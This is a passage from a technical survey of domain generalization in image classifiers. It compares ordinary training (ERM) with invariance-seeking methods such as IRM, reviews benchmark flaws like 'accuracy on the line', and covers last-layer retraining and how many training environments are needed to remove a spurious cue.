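*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* also distinguishes two kinds of test. Under a domain shift, the test images come from a new source, such as the fourth hospital. Under a subpopulation shift, a known cue is right for most of the data and wrong for a minority. CelebA, for example, contains very few blond men, so networks learn to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair. Researchers can score the minority separately in such a test, and ERM looks worst on that score, as it did in Puli and colleagues' experiments. A model can average well in a held-out environment and still score badly on the minority, because the held-out environment may contain few examples for which the cue is wrong.

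OoD-Bench, by Ye and colleagues, separates shifts in appearance from shifts in correlation. Going from photographs of dogs to drawings of dogs is a shift in appearance. Moving cows from grass to sand is a shift in correlation, because it changes the relation between grass and the label. Only a shift in correlation directly tests whether a network has discarded a cue. A network can fail on drawings simply because it has never learned what a drawn dog looks like, and seeking invariance among photographs may not help.

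A related distinction is between covariate shift, which changes the images that appear, and concept shift, which changes the relation between images and labels. *NICO++* (2023) measures both in several common datasets and introduces a new one with 200,000 images. It reports that the new dataset has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift of all those compared, and presents this as an advantage. This suits a test of whether a network recognises dogs in unfamiliar settings, since no method can prepare for labels that change their meaning. But a benchmark designed this way need not contain any cue whose relation to the label reverses.

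ERM and IRM did not separate on GOOD, a benchmark for graph data, even though it tests covariate shift and concept shift in different versions of each task. In a task on molecules, GOOD's *Leaderboard* lists ERM at 69.6 and IRM at 70.2 under covariate shift between molecular scaffolds, and at 72.5 and 71.8 under concept shift. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 1.3 to 2.8. When the molecules differed in size instead, ERM scored 59.2 and IRM 59.9 under covariate shift, and IRM failed to train properly under concept shift.

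Better-tuned versions of ERM have since overtaken more elaborate methods too. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary training but paid more attention to its details. For example, they used examples they had set aside to choose the length of training, then trained again with those examples included. Their *ERM++* beat MIRO and DiWA, two leading methods, by about one point across five DomainBed datasets. The same improvements helped DiWA, but it still scored below ERM++.

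### Why the rivals may fail

If ERM scores the same as a method designed to find invariant features, both may have found them, or neither may have. IRM is the best method to study to find out which happened, because its aim is explicit and its failures are well studied.

Write Φ for the representation and w for the classifier on top. IRM, as Arjovsky and colleagues define it, minimizes the total training error

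L₁(w∘Φ) + L₂(w∘Φ) + … + Lₘ(w∘Φ)

subject to the condition that, for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower error Lₑ than w does. Without the condition this is ERM.

The condition is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number w, and minimizes the sum over environments of

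Lₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Lₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

If scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would lower the error in some environment, the slope of the error there is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. For linear classifiers, the solutions approach those of the original problem as λ grows without limit.

In their small model, X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ is the cue. With squared error, the rule "predict X₁" has errors of 10 and 20 in the two training environments and a penalty of zero. The pooled ERM solution puts 15/16 of its weight on X₂, and its errors add up to 1.9. Its slopes are about +0.59 and −0.59, so its penalty is 0.69 times λ. The invariant rule scores better than the ERM solution only if λ is above about 41.

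Even a much larger λ doesn't remove the cue entirely. Starting from the invariant rule, a small weight b on X₂ lowers the error roughly in proportion to b, while the penalty need only grow as b⁴. Some positive weight therefore always lowers the total objective, and it vanishes only as λ goes to infinity. This helps explain why the choice of settings matters so much for IRM.

**Too few environments.** *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes exact solutions to IRM's original problem with unlimited data. In its model, every environment has the same invariant features and d cues whose average strength varies between environments. If everything is linear and there are more than d training environments, any solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the cues, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments, the best solution uses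 them.

IRM can keep cues that change between environments because several such cues can add up to something that doesn't change. Suppose grass and hedges are independent, equally noisy cues, each with its own score. In the first country, a cow raises the grass score by 1 and the hedge score by 3 on average, and a camel lowers them by the same amounts. In the second country, the amounts are 3 and 1. A cow therefore raises the sum of the scores by 4 on average in both countries. The best weight on the sum is the same in both, so a classifier that uses the sum with this weight satisfies IRM's condition. It also has a lower error than a classifier that ignores the scenery, so IRM chooses it. In a third country, where cows stand on sand without hedges, the sum is useless.

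Adding a third training country with average scores of 2 and 3 would prevent this, because no combination of the two cues is equally informative in all three countries. In general, each new environment rules out one more combination. But photographs contain many cues, and Rosenfeld and colleagues say in their talk on the paper that having more environments than cues seems unachievable in practice. They also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that satisfies IRM's condition can rely on cues alone and beat the best invariant predictor wherever the cues are strong enough.

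When features can enter the input non-linearly, as in photographs, even a large number of environments may not be enough to find invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an input's cues look like those of some training environment. For any other input, it uses all the features, exactly as the ERM solution would. Almost all training inputs have familiar cues, so the predictor agrees with the ideal invariant one on nearly the whole training set, and its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of cues grows. In an environment whose cues are sufficiently different, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If those cues reverse strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time.

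This proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find one. The switch looks contrived, but its existence means that a small penalty on the training environments doesn't prove invariance. If the training environments were varied enough to cover all possible cues, the switch could not go undetected, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM should then do just as well as IRM.

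*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that IRM can fail even when it finds a truly invariant predictor. There may be several such predictors, and the one that does best in the training environments can do badly in a new environment. The invariance argument has a similar problem, since several goals may correlate with reward equally well in every environment.

So a tie with IRM is weak evidence that ERM has discarded environment-specific cues. It would be strong evidence only if IRM reliably found invariant features, and there is little reason to think it does on real photographs.

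### Do the benchmarks test for cues?

A tie would also be unsurprising if using a cue did not hurt accuracy in the held-out environment. Suppose cows stand on grass 90% of the time in the training countries and 85% of the time in the held-out one. A network that uses grass as additional evidence will probably score higher there than one that ignores it, and its high score would then reflect its reliance on the cue.

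Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. They compare many models by plotting each one's accuracy on new examples from the training environments against its accuracy in the held-out environment. If the points lie close to a rising line, so that models that do better in the training environments also do better in the held-out one, the dataset shows "accuracy on the line".

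Colored MNIST shows why this pattern is a warning sign. When the misleading environment is held out, moving from the ideal shape classifier to the ideal colour classifier raises training accuracy from 75% to 85% but cuts held-out accuracy from 75% to 10%, so the correlation between the two is negative. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reliably reveals that a model relies on environment-specific cues, and prove that a strong positive correlation should not appear when those conditions hold.

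They then applied the test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most showed accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists only a few datasets as suitable for testing a model's robustness to cues, and recommends building more from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how data arise. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the team also examined CivilComments and found that harmful cues occur in text too.

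The same article describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If patients at a new hospital have received the same treatment, the tube is still an excellent cue there, and a model that uses it scores well on the benchmark. But that model fails on the patients who most need it, those with a collapsed lung who haven't received a tube yet.

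This criticism explains much of what DomainBed found. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that better accuracy within the training distribution is a dominant factor behind better accuracy outside it, which is the same idea as accuracy on the line. If it holds for most of the seven datasets, a method that gives up training accuracy to avoid environment-specific cues is unlikely to gain much accuracy outside the training distribution and may lose some.

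Accuracy on the line shows that a dataset cannot be used to distinguish models by their use of harmful cues, but the cues may still be present. All the models might rely on the same cue to about the same degree and differ only in how well they recognise animals. Their points would then lie on a rising line even if every model failed on cows without grass.

Later work suggests that this does happen. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the held-out data of widely used benchmarks and found subsets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. Because the search picks out images on which good models do badly, it could turn up a few odd examples by chance. They report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This result also weakens the common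 view that accuracy on the line is evidence that harmful cues are rare in practice.

Averages over environments can hide failures in the same way. ERM averaged 52.0% on Colored MNIST but scored only 10% in the misleading environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) therefore recommends looking at the worst environment. It added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. The methods' worst scores stayed far below their median scores when colour had its usual relation to the label in the new environment, but came much closer when that relation was reversed, as in the misleading environment.

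Even the score in a single environment combines several kinds of failure, so two methods could have the same score for different reasons. A network may misclassify a cartoon dog because it relies on the background, because its features do not respond to cartoons at all, or because it cannot recognize the dog even in a photograph. The usual evaluation does not reveal which is responsible, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into such components.

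### The case for ordinary training

Defenders of ERM can argue that data augmentation and pretraining, both part of modern training, together make a network robust enough in practice, even if varied environments alone don't lead ERM to find invariant features. DomainBed's ERM networks used both on all five real-image datasets, so its results give this view some support.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. DomainBed randomly crops and flips the images, changes their colours and turns one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal", since a network trained on the same cow in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. In effect, the practitioner adds environments in which a chosen cue is useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that augmentation removes the right cues only if the practitioner is lucky in choosing the alterations.

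Augmentation helped only a little overall, and its effect varied by dataset. For the published version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with and without augmentation, using two sizes of ResNet. On Terra Incognita, augmentation raised accuracy from 35.0% to 40.0% with the smaller network and from 41.5% to 46.1% with the larger one. On VLCS, it made no difference to accuracy with the smaller network and lowered it by about a point with the larger one. One would expect this if random changes of colour and framing remove some of the differences between Terra Incognita's camera sites but not those between the four collections in VLCS. They used no augmentation on Colored MNIST, because turning every image grey would have solved the problem only by building in the knowledge that colour should be ignored.

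Pretraining has a larger effect. All the networks for the five real-image datasets were pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the smaller pretrained ResNet with the larger one raised ERM's average accuracy on those datasets by about five points, from 58.0% to 63.3% with augmentation. CORAL's advantage over ERM on the same datasets was 1.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained networks in held-out environments depends mainly on their accuracy on ImageNet.

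Larger-scale pretraining continues this trend. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) averaged each network's weights over the course of training and then combined several such networks. With a pretrained ResNet-50 they reached 68.0% on DomainBed, about 4 points above plain ERM. With RegNetY-16GF, a larger pretrained network, they reached 76.6%, 6 points above plain ERM. Changing the pretrained network therefore raised plain ERM from roughly 64% to roughly 71%. Averaging over a training run still helped, but it does not use environment labels, so its gains are not evidence for invariance-seeking methods. Together with ERM++, these results suggest that stronger pretraining raises scores across methods without giving methods like IRM a clear lead.

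Pretraining may well reduce reliance on cues, because a pretrained network already has good features for recognising animals, so using grass as a cue improves its predictions less. Rosenfeld and colleagues also expect ERM to ignore cues unless they are at least moderately predictive across all environments, provided the environments differ enough. ERM may therefore discard many weak local cues without any special method.

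But a network might also score higher after pretraining because it has already seen images like those in the test, such as thousands of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many kinds of image that they may contain the test environments. In the ImageNet era, test sets were strictly different in style from the training images, but that can no longer be assumed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) observes that the usual definition of the problem does not address pretrained weights, even though the test environment is supposed to be unseen.

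Whether the network ignores a cue or was already trained on the new environment hardly matters to somebody who only wants a good classifier, but it matters a great deal for the invariance argument. That argument is a prediction about what a system will do in situations its training did not cover, and a held-out environment that appeared in pretraining is not such a situation. Better evidence would come from training a strongly pretrained network on data with a cue that experimenters had planted, then reversing the cue in the test, so that the network could not have learned from pretraining which way the cue would point.

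## Is an unused feature deleted from the network or still there?

A benchmark score depends only on a network's outputs, so it can't show why a network misclassifies a cow on sand as a camel. The network may never have learned the features that identify a cow, or it may have learned them but given more weight to the sand. The second problem is much easier to fix.

In most image classifiers, all the layers except the last produce a list of numbers called the representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Suppose one number is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's, and another is +1 for a grass background and −1 for sand. If the last layer gives the outline a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, the network classifies by the background whenever the two disagree, even though the representation contains the outline perfectly. Setting the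 background weight to 0 would repair the network.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced only the last layer of a trained network to test whether unused features were still there. They trained the network with ERM on the usual imbalanced data. Then they froze every layer but the last and fitted a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples in which every combination of label and cue was equally common, so the cue did not predict the label. Since the frozen layers did not change, any feature the new last layer can use must already have been in the representation.

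They did this on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a network predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
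| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs to know the group of every training example, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups. It therefore had little or no advantage. The averages in the table, which weight each group by its share of the training data, fell on all four datasets. ERM's reliance on the cue was raising its accuracy on the training mixture.

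A second experiment on Waterbirds removed the background cue from the test images. When every training image showed the bird on its usual background, with no waterbirds on land, the network scored only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images. On the same birds against plain grey, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could therefore tell the birds apart when the background gave no cue.

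These networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may already have learned bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also used images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy cue. The bottom half held the invariant feature, which was harder to learn. It showed either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the cue matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on test images whose halves indicated different labels. A linear probe fitted on balanced examples could still identify the bottom half from the representation with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but it did much worse for cars and trucks. When the cue matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three.

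The average-usefulness rule would not have predicted this, because the bottom half adds nothing once the network has learned a perfect cue. The rule describes which features decide the answers, but networks evidently also learn features they don't use.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) found something similar in DomainBed. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments, froze its representation, and fitted a new last layer on examples from all environments, including the held-out one, which the benchmark forbids using for training. This beat the best methods that followed the rules by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network all of whose layers were trained on all environments, though it trailed by about 5 points on a few environments. Refitting the last layer worked less well on the pretrained representation without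 ERM training, so ERM had contributed useful features.

The result shows that one set of weights can usually work in both the old environments and the new one, but those weights may rely on cues that happen to work in the new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a representation can be sufficient without consisting of meaningful features.

### Where retraining falls short

The new last layer needs examples in which the cue fails. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the training data and in the spare examples used for retraining. Retraining tended to help only when the spare examples were better balanced than the training data. Earlier work had reported gains even when the two were equally imbalanced, which would have meant that retraining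 favours the invariant feature by itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues traced those gains mainly to better balance.

The same experiments support the claim that ERM learns good features. A retrained network scored about as well on its worst group as a network trained entirely on data as balanced as the spare examples. Unbalanced training therefore did little harm to the features, and most of the problem was in the weights on those features. But the representation alone does not show which feature is invariant and which is the cue, and that information came from the balanced examples.

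Retraining also relies on ERM learning the features well and independently of one another, according to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). If every number in the representation responds to outline and grass in the same proportion, no set of weights can separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with shape and texture. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

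The gains are uneven on WILDS too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a new last layer on ERM features raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 74.3% to 95.1%. The spare examples used to fit that layer included some images from the test hospital. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.5% to 77.3%. But the score fell from 28.2 to 23.2 on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures, and from 51.1% to 48.0% on Amazon reviews. A last layer fitted on too few examples can be worse than the one it replaces, so these falls don't prove that the features were missing.

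Why does the original last layer choose badly when a good feature is available? Scale is one reason, as in Puli and colleagues' linear model. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimizes as

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + … + vᵣ²/λᵣ,

where λₖ is the variance of the representation along direction k and vₖ is the influence of that direction on the score. A direction with more variance is therefore cheaper to use.

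Whitening removes this discount by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It requires no information about the cue. On artificial data similar to Puli and colleagues', whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates, it still did far better than plain ERM. Holstege and colleagues also report gains on standard benchmarks, but note that changing only the last layer is sometimes not enough.

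Wrong labels are another possible reason. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compare two linear classifiers that both fit the training data perfectly by memorizing their exceptions. Let γ be the probability that the cue matches the true label, and let η be the share of labels that are flipped. A classifier that uses a perfect invariant feature must memorize a fraction η of the examples. One that uses the cue must memorize γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η), which is larger by (1 − γ)(1 − 2η). Label noise therefore reduces the invariant feature's advantage. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, the classifier that uses the cue must memorize 100 more examples than the other when all the labels are correct, but only 50 more when a quarter are wrong. On real datasets, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that methods more resistant to label noise beat ERM, and they suspect that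 cues do less damage in practice than the theory suggests.

### A theorem about learning both features

Researchers had explained ERM's failures in two ways: either it learns cues instead of invariant features, or it learns good features and then misuses them. Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues shows that, in a simple setting, ERM learns both cues and invariant features.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and an input with two patches, one of which is pure noise. The other patch is

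y · R(α) · v₁ + y · R(β) · v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions, and R(δ) is −1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. The feature along v₁ is wrong with probability α in every environment, so it is invariant. The feature along v₂ is the cue, wrong with probability β₁ in the first environment and β₂ in the second.

The theorem concerns gradient descent on the pooled log-loss of a two-layer network with a fixed second layer. It makes these assumptions:

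- α, β₁ and β₂ are all below ½, so both features are right more often than wrong in both environments.
- α is greater than (β₁ + β₂)/2, so the cue is more reliable on average.
- The activation function is linear, each environment supplies enough examples, and the starting weights and the noise have suitable sizes.

Then, with high probability, the network's alignment with both features grows and converges, and the cue's alignment grows by more at every step.

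The simulation uses the error rates of Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.2. If the network's output starts near zero, the first update raises the weight on the invariant feature in proportion to 1 − 2α = 0.5 and the weight on the cue in proportion to 1 − (β₁ + β₂) = 0.7. Because the activation is linear, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With unlimited data, the weights approach the log-odds of the two features. The answers therefore follow the cue, but the invariant feature also has a substantial weight.

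The network in the theorem cannot build complicated features because its activation is linear, and its last layer is not trained. The theorem therefore describes only which features the filters learn and how fast. An appendix treats non-linear activations. The second assumption also excludes an invariant feature that is always right.

Chen and colleagues argue that the quality of ERM's features limits how well invariance-seeking methods work. In their model, a heavily weighted IRMv1 penalty applied from the start prevents the network from learning either the invariant feature or the cue. After enough ERM training, IRMv1 strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the cue, but if ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, the next IRMv1 update weakens both. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 59.8% in the misleading environment with frozen ERM features and 70.6% with features from their own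 method, which repeatedly trains on the examples the network gets wrong. A network trained without the cue scores about 72%. In this experiment, ERM had learned the invariant feature, but not as well as it could have.

### Can a useless cue still be read?

Suppose the training data include enough countries with cows on sand that grass no longer helps predict the label. Does the network stop representing grass?

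Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, but their model suggests that an unused cue can remain in the network. Each filter begins with small random weights, so it responds slightly to the cue before training starts. If the cue is right exactly half the time on average, strengthening this response doesn't help predict the label. Training doesn't have to erase it from each filter either, because the cue doesn't affect the output as long as the responses cancel when the second layer adds them up. A probe can weight the filters differently and read the cue. Weight decay would gradually shrink the remaining responses toward zero.

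Non-linear networks may even learn the useless feature. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. It finds that these networks can learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside the predictive ones, and that this causes failures when the distribution shifts. So a cue that is useless on average can still enter the representation, and may do harm there.

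Training without labels suggests that a feature's presence in a network may depend little on its usefulness. In *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to summarize a graph so that the summary shared as much information as possible with all the graph's parts. The part that determines the label was small, and the misleading part was large. When they fitted a new last layer on these features, test accuracy was under 40% on both datasets, well below the result with ERM features. The features mostly represented the misleading part, so reweighting them could not supply the missing information about the label.

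Features learned through ordinary training can also retain information about the environment. Chen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen ERM features, some to predict the real label and others to predict the environment. The environment classifiers scored higher on all three datasets where they tried both, with scores of 82.2 against 77.3 on CivilComments, 56.2 against 42.0 on the satellite images of FMoW, and 52.4 against 23.2 on iWildCam. The comparison is rough because the two tasks have different numbers of classes, and the environment may have been useful for predicting the label during training.

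Galstyan and colleagues ran the same kind of test and got a different result. Their version of Colored MNIST has five environments, each with its own colour for each of three digits. After training, a linear classifier could not identify the training environment from the last hidden layer, even when the network was trained with plain ERM. Yet the error in an unseen environment was usually above 80%, worse than guessing. A network can produce this pattern by mapping every colour it has seen to the right digit. Its representation then contains the digit but not the environment, even though its answers depend entirely on colour. Failing to recover the environment from the representation is therefore poor evidence that a network has discarded the cue.

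Early in ERM training on Camelyon17, the hospital was easy to predict from the network's representations, but this became harder after a few epochs. The change did not help at unseen hospitals, where the representations became erratic and a linear classifier often could not separate healthy from cancerous tissue. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a pretrained network whose features clearly distinguished the hospitals and trained only a last layer on it. Error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining probably accounts for much of this gap, but the result shows that a representation can contain information about the hospital and still support accurate classification at a new one.

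In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all examples of a class end up with the same representation, and a probe could recover only the class. Hill and colleagues looked for neural collapse in Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI and found no strong sign of it, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Examples of the same class still differ inside the network, so their representations could still encode the background and other cues.

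### Readable features and used features

A probe can detect a feature that doesn't affect the network's answers, as the coats and dresses example showed. Testing whether a cue affects the answers requires changing the cue and seeing whether the answers change, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with grey backgrounds.

By that standard, ERM often fails to discard cues even in the weakest sense, which is to stop using them in the training environments. CelebA's test images come from the same collection as its training images, and ERM still misclassified more than half of the worst group.

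Getting a network to ignore a feature in new environments is harder. The retraining results show that weights suited to both old and new environments usually exist, but researchers found them using balanced examples or data from the new environment, and ordinary training has neither. Better features alone would not be enough to make ERM rely on the right ones.

The strongest sense of "discard", that training deletes the cue from the network, has the least support, although the evidence is less direct. None of these experiments planted a cue, made it useless throughout training and then probed for it. The theory suggests that such a cue would often remain, and results on Camelyon17 suggest that training can remove some information about the environment without making the network more reliable.

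A cue that remains in the network with a weight of zero does no harm as long as the weights don't change. But Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a large ImageNet network to rely less on backgrounds in only minutes on a single graphics processor. Retraining on examples where the background predicts the label would presumably restore that reliance just as fast.

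## How many environments, and how different, does it take to remove a cue?

By the average-usefulness rule, a new environment weakens a cue only if the cue is less useful there than in the environments already in the mixture. Adding photographs from a hundred more countries where cows stand on grass would leave grass as useful a cue as before.

### Adding an environment to Colored MNIST

In an appendix to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo tested this directly. They held out the environment in which colour matches the label only 10% of the time. They added a third training environment to the usual two, where colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the third, it matched 70% of the time in one version of the experiment and 20% in the other. Digit shape predicts the label correctly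 75% of the time in every environment, a log-odds of 1.10.

| Colour match in the training environments | Average | Log-odds of colour | Accuracy of the best pooled classifier where colour misleads | ERM's accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 1.73 | 10% | 26.5% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 1.39 | 10% | 16.3% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 0.55 | 75% | 52.6% |

Adding the 70% environment did not fix the failure. ERM even scored lower than it did with two environments, though this may be an artifact of the training settings. Salaudeen and Koyejo chose those settings by accuracy in the held-out environment itself, which inflates all three figures. When they chose the settings without using that environment, the network trained on two environments scored 10.0%.

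Adding the 20% environment removed most of the failure. Every other method also did better with it than with the 70% environment, though IRM and the paper's own method, TCRI, gained only 8 to 16 points. MLDG, ARM and V-REx all scored below 20% with the 70% environment and between 55% and 65% with the 20% one. Group DRO rose from 36.4% to 71.4%, about as high as a network can score without colour information.

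ERM still fell about 20 points short of that level, even though the best pooled classifier would have followed shape. The same was true of the best pooled classifier when Salaudeen and Koyejo held out each of the other three environments in turn. ERM scored 52.6% and 58.4% in the two cases where colour's log-odds in the training mixture was 0.55 or −0.55, and 64.2% and 67.0% where it was 0.41 or −0.41. Four scores are limited evidence, but they suggest that a cue too weak to decide the best classifier's answers can still mislead a trained network, and that it does so more when the cue is more predictive in the training mixture.

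The flipped labels in Colored MNIST may be part of the reason. In simulations by Qiao and Low, label noise raised error much more on examples where the cue fails than on other examples. Adding training examples lowered error on both groups, so the number of examples matters separately from the number of environments. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives conditions under which each environment needs fewer examples as the number of environments grows, but only down to a fixed minimum.

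Adding environments can also make a classifier rely on a cue again. Suppose colour matches the label 20% of the time in one environment and 85% of the time in each of the others. With six environments in total, the overall match rate is 74%, and the best pooled classifier uses shape. Adding another 85% environment raises the rate to 76%, and the best pooled classifier then uses colour.

### Many cues and few environments

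A photograph may contain thousands of cues besides colour. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove a lower bound for data with many cues. Two cues are enough to show the idea.

Each photograph can be plotted as a point, with its grass score on the horizontal axis and its hedge score on the vertical. In the only training country, cows cluster around (3, 1) and camels around (−3, −1). A line through the origin separates the clusters, so a classifier can do well there using scenery alone, and the training data contain no evidence against that line. If both cues flip in a new country, the cows move to (−3, −1), and the classifier labels them camels.

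Adding a second country may not help. If its cows cluster around (1, 3), the sum of the two scores works in both countries, and this could mislead IRM. More generally, draw an arrow from the origin to the average position of the cows in each country. Any two arrows that don't lie along the same line are on the same side of some line through the origin. The same is true of any d arrows when there are d cues, as long as no arrow is a combination of the others, so some combination of the cues points toward cows on average in all d environments.

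The theorem concerns what happens to such a classifier when the cues flip. Let I be the average contribution of the invariant features to a linear classifier's score for the right answer, C the contribution of the cues in one training environment, and s the spread of the score. If the features are normally distributed, the classifier's accuracy in that environment is

Φ((I + C)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the cues flip, the accuracy becomes Φ((I − C)/s), which is 50% or less if C is at least as large as I.

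The ratio I/s cannot exceed a limit m, which depends on the strength of the invariant features and the amount of noise. If training accuracy is at least Φ(2m), then I + C is at least 2I, so C is at least I. A linear classifier that reaches this accuracy in every training environment therefore does no better than chance in any flipped environment. For example, if the invariant features alone allow 75% accuracy and the cues are at least as noisy as those features, the accuracy threshold is 91%.

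Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that ERM will usually reach the threshold. They reason that cues normally far outnumber invariant features, which makes m small and puts the threshold only slightly above 50%. But strong invariant features raise the threshold. If those features alone allow 97.7% accuracy, the threshold is 99.997%, which few classifiers would reach. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against the invariance argument in the case its defenders care about most, where the invariant feature is always right.

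The other assumptions are also strong. Each environment has unlimited examples, the features combine linearly to form the input, and the test environments exactly reverse the average of every cue. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues call the assumptions of their linear model fairly special.

The theorem assumes at most d training environments, where d is the number of cue dimensions, so the number of environments needed could grow in proportion to the number of cues. IRM faces a similar limit. The proof doesn't use the assumption of at most d environments, which ensures that, for arrows in general position, some combination of cues works in all the environments.

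The number of cues is a poor guide to how many environments are enough. Two environments can make any number of cues useless if the second reverses every cue's correlation with the label, because the opposite correlations cancel in the pooled average. But in the first version of Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiment, ERM failed with three training environments and only one cue, colour, because colour was correlated with the label in the same direction in all three.

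The number of environments is more informative when they differ at random. If each environment's arrow for two cues points in a random direction, the chance that all n arrows lie on one side of some line through the origin is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 75% for three environments, 50% for four and about 2% for ten. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies a general version of the problem, in which a learner collects data from randomly sampled environments and must do reasonably well on every environment in the same family. Random sampling can still miss a rare conflict. If cows avoid grass in one country out of a thousand, a random sample of a hundred countries has about a 90% chance of missing it.

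Environment labels can greatly reduce the number of environments needed. Iterative feature matching, proposed by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, looks for combinations of features whose spread is the same across a small group of environments, discards the rest, and repeats this with a fresh group. Each round can halve the number of cue dimensions, so removing 1,000 takes about ten rounds, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d. In a simulation with 32 cue dimensions and between 3 and 15 environments, this method was more accurate than ERM and IRM. The environments therefore contained enough information to find the invariant features, but ERM did not use it because it ignores the labels.

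### Is a larger shift enough?

If the kind of difference matters more than the number of environments, larger differences might be enough to remove a cue. In their AAAI paper *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) claim that ERM approaches invariant prediction as the shift between training environments grows.

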